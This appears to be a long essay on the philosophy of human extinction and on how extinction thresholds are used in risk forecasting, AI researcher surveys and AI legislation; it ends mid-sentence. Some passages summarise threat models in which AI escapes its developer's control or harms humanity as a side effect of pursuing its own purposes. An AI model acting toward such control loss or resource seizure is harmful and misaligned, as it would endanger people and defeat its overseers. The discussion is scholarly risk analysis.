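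Scheffler claims that some activities get their value partly from the expectation that people will flourish long after we are dead. Sinclair (2020), in *Why should we care if humans die out?*, describes such activities. A medical researcher may be working towards a cure that nobody will find until after her death. Philosophers, novelists and athletes take part in practices with a long history and expect other people to carry them on. Much of teaching and conservation consists of handing things down. If a teacher stopped expecting people to flourish after her death, her work would immediately lose some of its point, even if extinction were decades away.

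People find their work worth doing even though they know they will die. Scheffler doubts that they would still find it worth doing if they knew humanity was about to end. He therefore concludes, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that in one respect people care more about humanity's survival than about their own.

Scheffler's argument relies on a prediction about how people would feel if there were no later generations. Hiller (2023) observes in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* that people's behaviour suggests they value future generations much less than present ones. Scheffler can reply that people take later generations for granted, as they do air, so their ordinary behaviour is poor evidence of how they would react to the loss. This reply is plausible for a researcher, but less so for someone whose chief pleasures are dinner with friends and walks by the sea.

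A harder problem is that humanity will end one day whatever anybody does. If the last generation's activities lose their value because nobody follows, then the generation before hands its work to people who can do little with it, and the loss might spread back to us. The philosopher Mark Johnston, in a review of the book, asked whether life would then be a Ponzi scheme, in which every generation relies on a later one for the value of its activities. The natural reply is that these activities need a long future but not an endless one. A cancer researcher needs some decades, and a novelist might hope for a few centuries of readers. Friendship needs no successors, so even the last people would still have something of value.

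The reply seems right, but it limits what the argument can show. If humanity dies out ten thousand years from now, the researcher loses nothing, and only people who live near the end have this reason to regret it. The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favor extinction. Our descendants may then face a conflict, possibly a tragic one, between living on for what they love and a duty to end the species.

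Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), adds a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's attachments. Humanity is valuable in itself, so we have reason to try to extend the chain of human generations indefinitely, in conditions that allow people to flourish. This avoids the limit of reasons based on attachment, but it brings his view close to Frick's.

### Work that humanity has started

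Much of what Scheffler wants would be safe even if culture stopped changing, as long as each generation could continue the activities of the one before. Knutzen thinks something would still be missing. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and have farmed for about 12,000, and many of the greatest advances in science and politics are only a century or two old. If extinction came soon, it would interrupt humanity's unfinished projects.

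His argument has three premises: that humanity has already begun some projects with a goal, that reaching or approaching the goal would be valuable, and that extinction would prevent this. The loss he describes is a loss of progress, and his main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. Art doesn't seem to have a goal of this kind. Picasso is supposed to have remarked, after visiting the prehistoric paintings at Lascaux, that we have learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It may be valuable for people to keep painting, but painting would never be finished. The goal must also be worth reaching whether or not anyone has started, because having begun a climb doesn't by itself give a climber a reason to get to the top.

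Knutzen also leaves out justice, which is more surprising. He accepts that feeding people may be more important than sending another probe into space. But we ought to prevent hunger *if* there are people, which gives no reason for there to be people. Finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere might give such a reason. Knutzen rejects Ord's suggestion that humanity should survive partly to put right its past wrongs on the same grounds. Of the three achievements on Parfit's list (science, art and progress towards a just world), only science clearly provides the kind of reason Knutzen has in mind.

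Knutzen holds well-being fixed to check that this isn't just an indirect way of valuing it. Suppose future people will be equally happy whether or not they discover a single theory of all physical forces. He thinks the future with the discovery would still be more meaningful. He also compares a long future in which culture achieves little with a shorter one in which it reaches its full potential. If people are on average equally happy in both, the longer future contains more happiness, but Knutzen thinks someone could still have reason to choose the shorter one.

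Knutzen raises an objection to this himself. If thousands of people held lamps in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody ever saw it and the people holding the lamps got nothing out of it, the exercise would be pointless. A critic may say the same of scientific progress that makes no one better off. Knutzen replies that science, unlike the lamps, pursues a genuine good and gives meaning to the lives of people who take part in it. He adds that a critic who insists that only well-being matters is assuming what is in dispute. The first part of the reply is better, because somebody understands a discovery even if it makes nobody happier, whereas nobody sees the pattern.

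If humanity had finished all its worthwhile projects, or had never begun any, this argument would give no reason to think extinction bad. Knutzen accepts this because he offers the argument as one reason among several. He also thinks that creating a happy person may benefit that person, and that this might be at least a weak reason to create them.

### Duties to past people and to humankind

Knutzen is sceptical that debts to the past give us a reason to continue, but Kaczmarek and Beard defend this view in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*. Contractualists may say that ending the species would wrong nobody if everyone alive agreed to it. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that it would wrong our forebears, who gave up life, limb and livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. On their account, someone who makes a sacrifice for another person's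 good entrusts that person with a duty to get as much value from it as possible.

A labourer might die building a sea wall to protect his town's children, who then grow up safely and live long lives. If the townspeople decide two centuries later to have no more children, his sacrifice has still succeeded in one sense, because the wall protected the people he had in mind. In another sense, some of its benefit is wasted, because the wall could have protected many more. Finneron-Burns, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), argues that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous, and that this affects how persuasive it is to say that extinction would waste past sacrifices. She also objects that the argument assumes without support that people benefit from coming into existence. If they don't, it is hard to see what benefit is wasted when no more children are born.

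An appeal to trust partly answers this. If the labourer entrusted the wall to the town, the townspeople may owe it to him not to squander it, whatever they think about the benefits of existence. But making a sacrifice for others can't oblige them to do just anything. A father who works himself to death so that his son can become a priest doesn't oblige the son to enter the church. The duty to past people therefore looks real but fairly weak, and it is hard to believe it could require anyone to have children.

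Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher of technology, published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. The book starts from the power that technology has given people to end humanity or remake it. Earlier moral philosophers could assume that there would be people in the future. Jonas proposes that our actions must now be compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life", a duty he grounds in neither the dead nor the unborn. This duty requires that future people exist and that they be human in the full sense.

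Humans are the only beings we know of that can take responsibility for anything. Jonas's model of responsibility is the newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges any adult who sees it to help. He argues that the first duty of beings who can recognise such an obligation is to ensure that such beings continue to exist, because without them there could be no responsibility at all. This duty is owed to the idea of humanity rather than to merely possible people, who have no right to be born. Jonas thought an individual's right to commit suicide was at least debatable, but that humanity has no such right.

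The same argument applies to protecting humanity's character. Jonas worried about drugs that control behaviour and about the genetic alteration of human beings. If medication left a contented population unable to answer for anything it did, humans would still exist, and might be very happy, but on Jonas's account we would have failed in our duty. That duty is to safeguard our descendants' ability to have duties, more than their happiness.

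A critic can grant that responsibility requires responsible beings and still ask why there should be any. Fires can't be put out without firefighters, but a world without fires is no worse for lacking firefighters. Similarly, if everybody is gone, no one neglects a child or breaks a promise. Jonas answers that responsibility is more than a remedy for problems. Living things strive to go on living, so nature contains purposes, and he holds that a world with purposes is better than one without them. Many philosophers would deny that facts about what living things strive for can show what ought to exist. Jonas later conceded that he could offer a thoughtful person grounds for choosing his view, but not a proof. Without the claims about nature, his argument comes close to Frick's, except that it relies mostly on a single capacity, the capacity for responsibility.

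### Can anyone weigh the extra value?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, argues that we should be wary of adding further values to the well-being of future people. On the simpler view, the value of humanity's future is just the total well-being of the lives in it. He compares extinction, in which people die out without anyone being killed, with various futures in which people carry on. If every future life would be miserable, with no chance of improvement, extinction seems better, so whatever extra value humanity has can't outweigh unlimited misery. If every life would be barely worth living, survival seems better, and the difficulty lies in the cases between these two.

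Suppose that a future contains a thousand lives, each worth either 1 or −1. If only well-being counts, survival is better than extinction when more than 500 of the lives are good. Now suppose that humanity's existence adds a value of 100. A future with 451 good lives and 549 bad ones has a total well-being of −98, and the extra 100 brings it to 2, so survival is still better. If one more of the lives were bad instead of good, survival and extinction would be equally good. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose 100 as the extra value rather than 10 or 900. He thinks an extra value so small that a single life can outweigh it is hardly worth positing.

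Defenders could say the values are too different to compare exactly. Neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius, but they weren't exactly equal, since one more good paper by Einstein wouldn't have put him ahead. In the same way, a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo replies that the same problem arises elsewhere. A future in which every life is bad would presumably be worse than extinction, so as the bad lives increase there must be a first future that is worse, and again nobody can say why it should be that one.

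This shows that the extra value is hard to weigh, but so are other values. Nobody can say how many hours of boredom a friendship is worth, yet few people conclude that friendship has no value beyond the pleasure it brings. Fanciullo concedes that he hasn't shown the views to be false, and that the right weight might exist without our knowing it. Not everyone can accept his simpler alternative, either. People who think that adding happy lives is no gain can't say that extinction is bad because it prevents happiness, and they most need another reason to think it bad.

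The philosopher Owen Clifton, in a paper announced by Queen's University, points out that a dystopia may contain more net happiness than a utopia. He thinks it would be terrible to lose the utopia but not the dystopia, and the simpler view, which only adds up happiness, can't explain why.

Fanciullo's comparison also tests only whether survival is better than extinction, not by how much. Suppose humanity's existence adds a million units of value, but only when total well-being isn't negative. The extra million would almost never change which outcome is better, but it would make losing a good future a million units worse, which matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction. The drawback is that one life getting slightly worse could remove the whole million. Later, in *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo accepts that many views on which humanity's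 extra value depends on a condition can escape the recent objections, though he thinks they still face a challenge.

### What would have to survive

An asteroid that killed everyone next century would destroy everything that these philosophers want to preserve, so they could work together to stop it without agreeing on why. Frick describes a future that might divide them, in which humans go on existing as separate generations, each starting from scratch with no knowledge that an earlier one ever lived. He says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost even though the species survived. These people could still talk, reason and make art, so some of what he values would remain. Scheffler's chain of generations would be broken even though births continued. Science would restart with each generation and never get far, which would defeat Knutzen's hopes for it. Yet Jonas's duty might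 be largely fulfilled, as long as these people could still take responsibility for what they did.

Whether this future is nearly as bad as extinction depends on which of four things one wants to preserve: a valued kind of being, a chain of generations, a set of projects or a capacity for responsibility. While humans remain much as they are, keeping the species alive is a reasonable way to preserve all four. If people changed a great deal, some of these could be lost even though *Homo sapiens* survived, and some might outlast the species.

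## What extinction does in risk assessment

Risk analysts can use extinction as a criterion without settling why humanity should survive, because it marks the point after which nobody can learn from the mistake. Engineers have made flying safer largely by investigating crashes, and after a pandemic that killed one person in ten, the survivors could work out which precautions had failed. People have to prevent human extinction without any past cases to learn from or to use in estimating how likely it is.

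Much of the argument about dangerous AI is about whether people could recover from a failure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments made on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks, argued that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent machine, argued that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but get no second chance with existential risks. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how quickly more capable systems would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

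The researchers compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and judged 82 per cent incompatible. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes, while arguments about AI and human relationships depended much more on the speakers' values. This is some evidence that people with different values can work together to prevent extinction. But across the podcast, speakers left more than two-fifths of their value judgements unstated, so, as with the Center for AI Safety's statement, they may agree less than they appear to.

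Extinction also gives people an endpoint they can describe without saying what is good or bad. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls such a definition purely descriptive. Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested to her that descriptive definitions might suit scientific settings that discourage value judgements, and might help when people's values differ. Greaves isn't convinced, and thinks neither kind of definition is clearly better for discussion. People who share a descriptive definition can agree that an event belongs to the class but still disagree about how bad it is. If the class contains only terrible events by definition, they will disagree instead about which events belong in it.

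A descriptive definition seems better for forecasting. A forecaster can estimate the chance that nobody will be alive in 2100, but can't estimate the chance of losing most of the future's value without first deciding what makes a future valuable. With a date such as 2100, the forecaster also doesn't have to work out how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, since almost any extinction by then would be premature.

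Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark. She defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, and measures the value of humanity's future by the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She can then compare disasters that people survive with that loss. The method fails for anyone who thinks extinction would not be very bad. Someone who wants humans to die out because of what they do to animals, for example, would consider an event "as bad as extinction" an improvement. Greaves suggests that this person could base a different benchmark on the value of human lives alone.

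### A likely disaster and an unlikely extinction

Suppose event A has a 10 per cent chance of killing 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people, while event B has a 0.01 per cent chance of killing everyone. A would kill 80 million people if it happened, so its expected toll is 8 million. B's expected toll is 800,000. Someone who counts only deaths will therefore consider A ten times as dangerous as B.

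B can overtake A only if the future people it would prevent also count. If F is the number of people who would otherwise have lived later, the expected loss from B is

0.0001 × (8 billion + F),

which is greater than 8 million when F is more than 72 billion. This assumes that A has no lasting effects, and that a life that never begins counts for as much as a life cut short.

Sagan's 500 trillion future people would put B far ahead, but other estimates are much lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts in relevant fields and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) estimated how many people would be born from 2023 onwards. Williams, who wrote up these results with the institute, reports a median of 500 billion among the superforecasters and 135 billion among the experts. In a separate survey of college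 graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, the median was 9 billion.

| Future lives lost in B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 8 million | 0.8 million |
| 9 billion (graduates' median) | 8 million | 1.7 million |
| 72 billion | 8 million | 8 million |
| 135 billion (experts' median) | 8 million | 14.3 million |
| 500 billion (superforecasters' median) | 8 million | 50.8 million |

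The graduates' figure would leave A ahead, but it is probably too low. Williams cites a projection in which at least 10 billion more people are born before 2200 even though women have only 1.2 children on average. The experts' figure puts B ahead, but A is ahead again if a future life counts for half as much as a present one. With 500 billion future people, B stays ahead as long as a future life counts for at least about a seventh as much as a present one. There is also great uncertainty around the medians. The superforecasters' 90 per cent interval ran from 11.7 billion to 100 trillion. An expected value depends on the average, not the median, and the largest possibilities can dominate the average.

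The assumption that A has no lasting effects matters even more. If the population instead stayed 1 per cent smaller for as long as humanity lasted, A would have a one-in-ten chance of preventing 1 per cent of all future lives, an expected loss of one future life in a thousand. B's expected loss is one in ten thousand. A would therefore be worse however long the future was, and counting more future people would widen the gap.

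Much less than that would keep A ahead. If A permanently reduced the number of future lives by a tenth of 1 per cent, or raised the later risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, B's expected loss could never exceed A's. In this example, a long future makes extinction the greater expected loss only if recovery from A is almost complete. Populations often recover from disasters, as Europe's did after the Black Death.

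### Making extinction something people can forecast

The tournament's organisers set numerical thresholds so that participants would all forecast the same events. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says that probably nothing in recorded history qualifies as a catastrophe, because the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

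The 169 participants made individual forecasts and then debated them in teams. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the chance of extinction at 6 per cent. The median superforecaster put them at 9 per cent and 1 per cent. Hadshar, writing with the institute, lists the superforecasters' medians for particular dangers. The figures for pathogens come from a survey after the tournament.

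| Cause, by 2100 | More than 10% of people die within five years | Fewer than 5,000 people remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

In these forecasts, nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Natural pathogens are slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe and much less likely to cause extinction. An official who used these forecasts to rank dangers would therefore get a different order depending on whether the threshold was catastrophe or extinction.

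The experts were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, with medians of 12 per cent for catastrophe and 3 per cent for extinction. Debate didn't bring the two groups' estimates together, and it is hard to tell which group to trust more. Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded them for predicting other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction risk. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who may know each other's views.

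The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so a good short-run record doesn't help anyone choose between the 1 per cent and 6 per cent estimates.

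Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that five of 157 forecasters put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at exactly zero. These answers don't show up in the median, but they matter for expected value. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an event can mean an enormous expected loss if enough future lives depend on it, but if the chance is zero, the expected loss is zero however many lives are at stake.

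### How few people are too few?

A population below 5,000 isn't extinct, so the organisers were assuming that a group this small might not last. Estimates of the smallest population that could survive vary widely. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed, as a rule of thumb, that an animal population needs at least 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term, and 500 to keep enough genetic variation over the long term. Lochran Traill and colleagues later collected estimates for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200 individuals.

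Some estimates of the smallest human population that could sustain itself come from studies of hypothetical voyages to other stars. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that a crew of 98 could sustain itself for more than six thousand years if its members followed strict rules about who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith wanted a crew large enough to survive accidents and epidemics as well, and estimated that this would take between 14,000 and 44,000 people.

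The spread comes mostly from different assumptions about what the group has to survive, and for how long. Survival also depends on whether people can reach one another, which a head count doesn't measure. Four thousand survivors in one fertile valley, with tools and a library, may have better prospects than 20,000 scattered across the world in bands of 40. Wangjie Hu and colleagues estimate from genetic data that our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 900,000 years ago and stayed near that level for over 100,000 years, though other geneticists dispute this. The tournament's threshold is a workable convention, but a population could fall below it and recover, or stay above it for a while and still die out.

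By any of these estimates, extinction is hard to bring about. In 2025 researchers at the American think tank RAND examined whether AI could cause it through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate. They judged that this would be extremely difficult, but couldn't rule it out. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, written by a RAND scientist for Scientific American, argues the case for general readers. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people, for example, would still leave 800,000 alive, far more than even Smith thought necessary.

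According to Hadshar, some tournament participants similarly argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. Others replied that an AI might not need to hunt anyone down, because it might use up resources that people need or make the Earth uninhabitable by cooling it for its own purposes. Listing the weapons an AI could use is more helpful for assessing the risk of deliberate killing than the risk that people would die as a side effect. And even if the imaginary disease had a low chance of causing extinction, it would still have killed 7,999,200,000 people.

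### What surveys of AI researchers measure

The best-known figures for extinction risk from AI come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, but they cover more than extinction. In the main question, researchers estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance and permanent loss of power a 14 per cent chance should answer 15 per cent. The question also has no deadline, so nobody can compare the answers directly with the tournament's forecasts for 2100.

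The newest round took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports a mean answer of 18.3 per cent and a median of 10 per cent. The median had doubled from 5 per cent in 2023, but this probably exaggerates the change in researchers' estimates, because people tend to answer in round numbers. With three versions of the question combined, 51 per cent of the researchers answered at least 10 per cent, so the median would have fallen below 10 if slightly fewer had done so. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

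The 2023 survey shows more clearly how wording affects the answers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked different researchers different versions of the question. The median answer was 5 per cent when the question was about AI advances in general causing extinction or disempowerment, and 10 per cent when it was about human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances might lead to that outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Mentioning loss of control may have brought to mind a story that respondents found easy to believe.

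AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey on the grounds that four versions of the question got similar answers, with a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other. That is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously. But the difference between 5 and 10 per cent matters in a risk calculation, because doubling the probability doubles the expected loss.

Wording made a much larger difference when AI Impacts asked about the timing of AI progress. In the newest round, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey are unsure why the gap is so large. Respondents' answers about extinction deserve at least as much caution as these dates, which differ by 56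 years for nearly the same achievement.

Survey estimates also depend on who answers. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses and got replies from about a tenth of them. It drew its sample from people who had published at leading AI venues, so researchers at the most advanced companies, who now publish less there, were probably underrepresented. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report from SMARTmania, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of such companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at at least 10 per cent. But the interviewers found people through their own contacts, and those with something to say were the most likely to agree.

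*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was about 50 per cent. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not typical, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, so the gap between the audience and the researchers doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

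Some critics think that asking about extinction at all distorts survey results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers the complaint that such questions encourage people to see AI as an existential threat. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let researchers state their concerns in their own words. The team sorted thousands of answers by hand and found that researchers' worries were more varied and immediate than extinction. The two kinds of survey needn't conflict, because a researcher can worry mostly about misinformation and still think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction.

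*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which over half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. They might favour this because of extinction, but also because of lost jobs or concentrated power, so we can't infer from their answers what they believe about extinction.

### The thresholds governments use

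Legislators set the threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing certain things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, but the amended act follows California's definition.

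These numbers suit a law, though they would be absurd as a definition of the worst that could happen to humanity. Officials can investigate an incident that kills 60 people, punish a company that concealed the danger, and change the rules before something worse happens. A law that applied only to extinction could never lead to a prosecution. But some routes to extinction might not begin with a disaster large enough to meet even this low threshold. For example, a gradual loss of control over many years might involve no single incident that killed 50 people.

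Researchers sometimes choose a threshold between these extremes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI over three rounds. If developers and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These forecasts sound far more alarming than the tournament's partly because they cover smaller catastrophes. The study's examples were more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, while the tournament's threshold was the death of 10 per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people. A purely financial disaster could count as catastrophic in the study, so we can learn little about extinction from its results.

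Asteroid policy has moved towards smaller disasters. In 1998 the United States Congress gave NASA the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which could cause global harm. In 2005 it extended the goal to asteroids of 140 metres, which could devastate a region. Astronomers' international warning network now issues a notice for objects wider than about ten metres if the chance of impact exceeds 1 per cent. In early 2025 the asteroid 2024 YR4, perhaps 60 metres wide and large enough to destroy a city, passed that threshold, but further observations soon ruled out a collision with Earth. Searching for smaller asteroids was a sensible next step once astronomers had found most of the largest ones, because an impact that destroys a city is far more likely than one that kills everyone.

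### Why extinction risk makes people impatient

As Growiec and Prettner argue, having children can offset the risk of one's own death but not the risk of extinction. In their model, each person has a yearly chance m of dying from ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance M of going extinct. For a selfish person, each further year of delay multiplies the value of a future benefit by

(1 − m)(1 − M).

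The two risks enter this formula in the same way because a selfish person loses the benefit in either case. If the person instead cares equally about everyone in the family line, and births exactly replace deaths, ordinary deaths no longer reduce the value of saving, since someone in the family will be there to enjoy the benefit. The multiplier then becomes 1 − M.

The table shows how much weight a benefit in a hundred years would have compared with the same benefit today. The risks are illustrative.

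| Yearly risk of ordinary death | Yearly risk of extinction | Weight for a selfish person | Weight for a family line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.1% | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.13 | 0.37 |

Doubling the ordinary death rate makes no difference to the family line, while a higher extinction risk cuts the weight from 0.90 to 0.37. Growiec and Prettner also consider a gene's perspective. Because a gene passes to only about half of a parent's children, having children protects it only partly against ordinary death.

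In the model, people's willingness to pay to prevent extinction depends on how high they believe the risk is, so a credible warning of extinction could make them less willing to pay. This paradox of doom resembles Thorstad's result that lowering the risk in every century is worth much less when the risk is high.

The impatience in the model depends on not knowing when extinction will come. If everyone knew that an asteroid would strike in exactly 200 years, the model would give no extra reason to discount benefits that arrive before then. Scheffler would expect people to lose motivation much earlier, as their research and teaching came to seem pointless, but the model includes only people's preferences about when to consume, not the projects that give them a reason to save.

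Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe a measure will reduce the risk can approve it and also become more patient, because they now expect a safer future. This is a large exception, since few people would fund a safety programme they expected to fail. The paradox is a bigger problem for work with distant and uncertain benefits, such as basic research that might make a later safety measure possible.

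## Catastrophes that leave humans alive

A count of survivors leaves out what their lives are like and what they can still do. If a catastrophe had to cause extinction to be of the worst kind, no disaster would qualify as long as enough people survived to keep having children. Finneron-Burns tests this idea with three cases in which *Homo sapiens* survives.

In Finneron-Burns's Last Man Standing case, almost everyone dies, leaving perhaps one man and one woman. In The Stupid Virus, the population may be as large as ever, but an infection has destroyed everyone's ability to reason. People no longer have complex language, make art or discover anything scientific. Finneron-Burns argues that anyone who values humanity for its achievements should think this no better than extinction. Someone who cares only about happiness might disagree, since people who can't reason may still enjoy warm weather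 and one another's company.

In the Hell on Earth scenario, every human leads a wretched life, perhaps because the climate has collapsed or a repressive government rules the world. Here the person who cares about happiness has the strongest reason to prefer extinction. Finneron-Burns suspects most people wouldn't say humanity had survived.

She solves this by redefining "humanity" as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so that humanity goes extinct in all three cases. (It also goes extinct if machines take over everything humans do, which is a separate dispute.) This keeps extinction as the test, but a forecast of how many people will be alive in 2100 would no longer be a forecast about extinction. Extinction would also become reversible, since humanity would come back if the virus wore off after two hundred years. And it seems strange to tell the victims of Hell on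 Earth that humanity has ended, when they are the people with the strongest claim to be rescued. It is clearer to keep the biological meaning of "extinction" and find another name for the wider class of disasters.

### Extinction or lost potential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is "endurable" if people can recover from the damage or find ways to cope with it, and "terminal" if it kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects. Bostrom used the name "existential risk" for risks that are both global and terminal. These would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrific, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, though it might still be terminal for the peoples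 it persecuted.

The same empire could be an existential catastrophe if it never ended. Bostrom classed a stable world government as a "crunch" if, for example, a religious or ecological movement takes over and stops technological progress for good, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and as a "shriek" if the rulers have advanced technology but allow only a small part of the good it could bring. (His other categories are "bangs", which are sudden extinctions, and "whimpers", which are slow declines in which an advanced civilisation loses the things we value.) Past tyrannies have ended in revolt, defeat or quarrels over the succession, so a permanent one would need a new way of holding on to power, and Bostrom suggested advanced surveillance or mind control.

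A later version of the scheme, in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), relies on technological maturity, the point at which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before that point, so the meaning of "premature" doesn't depend on a guess about humanity's natural lifespan. The other existential catastrophes are permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity but can achieve only a small part of its potential; and subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes irreparably wrong. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a shorter definition, quoted by Greaves, of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord doesn't mention extinction separately,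 because an extinct humanity has no potential left.

These definitions cover Finneron-Burns's three cases, provided that nothing ever reverses them. They also cover some futures that many people would welcome. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years. If those people were happy and had technology slightly better than ours, their future would still be permanent stagnation under the 2013 scheme, and therefore an existential catastrophe, because they would never reach technological maturity. Their future would contain 10^16 lives of a century each. Bostrom's lower estimate for biological humans spread across the accessible universe is 10^34 years of life, or 10^32 such lives, which is 10^16 times as many.

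On the total view, the loss is that large. Others may think that the inhabitants of this peaceful Earth have had most of what anyone could reasonably want. Bostrom's definition allows for this, because it doesn't require an existential catastrophe to be bad overall. One might even be welcome if it prevented something worse. So a planner can't conclude that people ought to prevent an event just because it counts as an existential catastrophe.

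*Calamity Theory* objects instead that Bostrom never built genocide into his philosophy. People who commit genocide try to remake humanity permanently by removing some ways of being human from the earth, and *Calamity Theory* argues that this already fits the definition of a permanent constraint on humanity's potential. Bostrom does mention genocide, but as a local risk that is terminal for the people it destroys. Whether it is also existential depends on how large a loss has to be to count as "drastic". The end of a people and its language is permanent, but anyone measuring it against everything humanity might ever achieve could consider it too small a loss to be existential.

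### Replacing potential with expected value

Greaves agrees that extinction is too narrow a criterion of catastrophe. She mentions tyranny, a collapse without recovery, and climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. But she thinks "potential" is a poor measure of what such events destroy.

If potential means the value of the best future that is still possible, hardly anything reduces it. Even after extinction, humanity could in principle return through a random fluctuation of matter. Greaves's more realistic counterexample is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and will very probably last until humans die out. People have about a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it, so potential in this sense is hardly reduced.

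Let extinction be worth 0. Before the takeover, the expected value of the future is 100, and a free future would still be worth 100 after it. A future spent under the regime is worth 5. Once the regime is in power, the expected value of the future is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95.

The expected value of humanity's future has fallen by about 94 per cent, but the best possible future is still worth 100, so there is no loss if we judge only by that future.

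Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity behaved as well as possible from now on. Greaves rejects this too, since many of these catastrophes are feared because people don't expect humanity to behave that well. Assuming ideal conduct would remove permanent dictatorships from the list. She concludes that "potential" works only if it means expected value.

On her definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if

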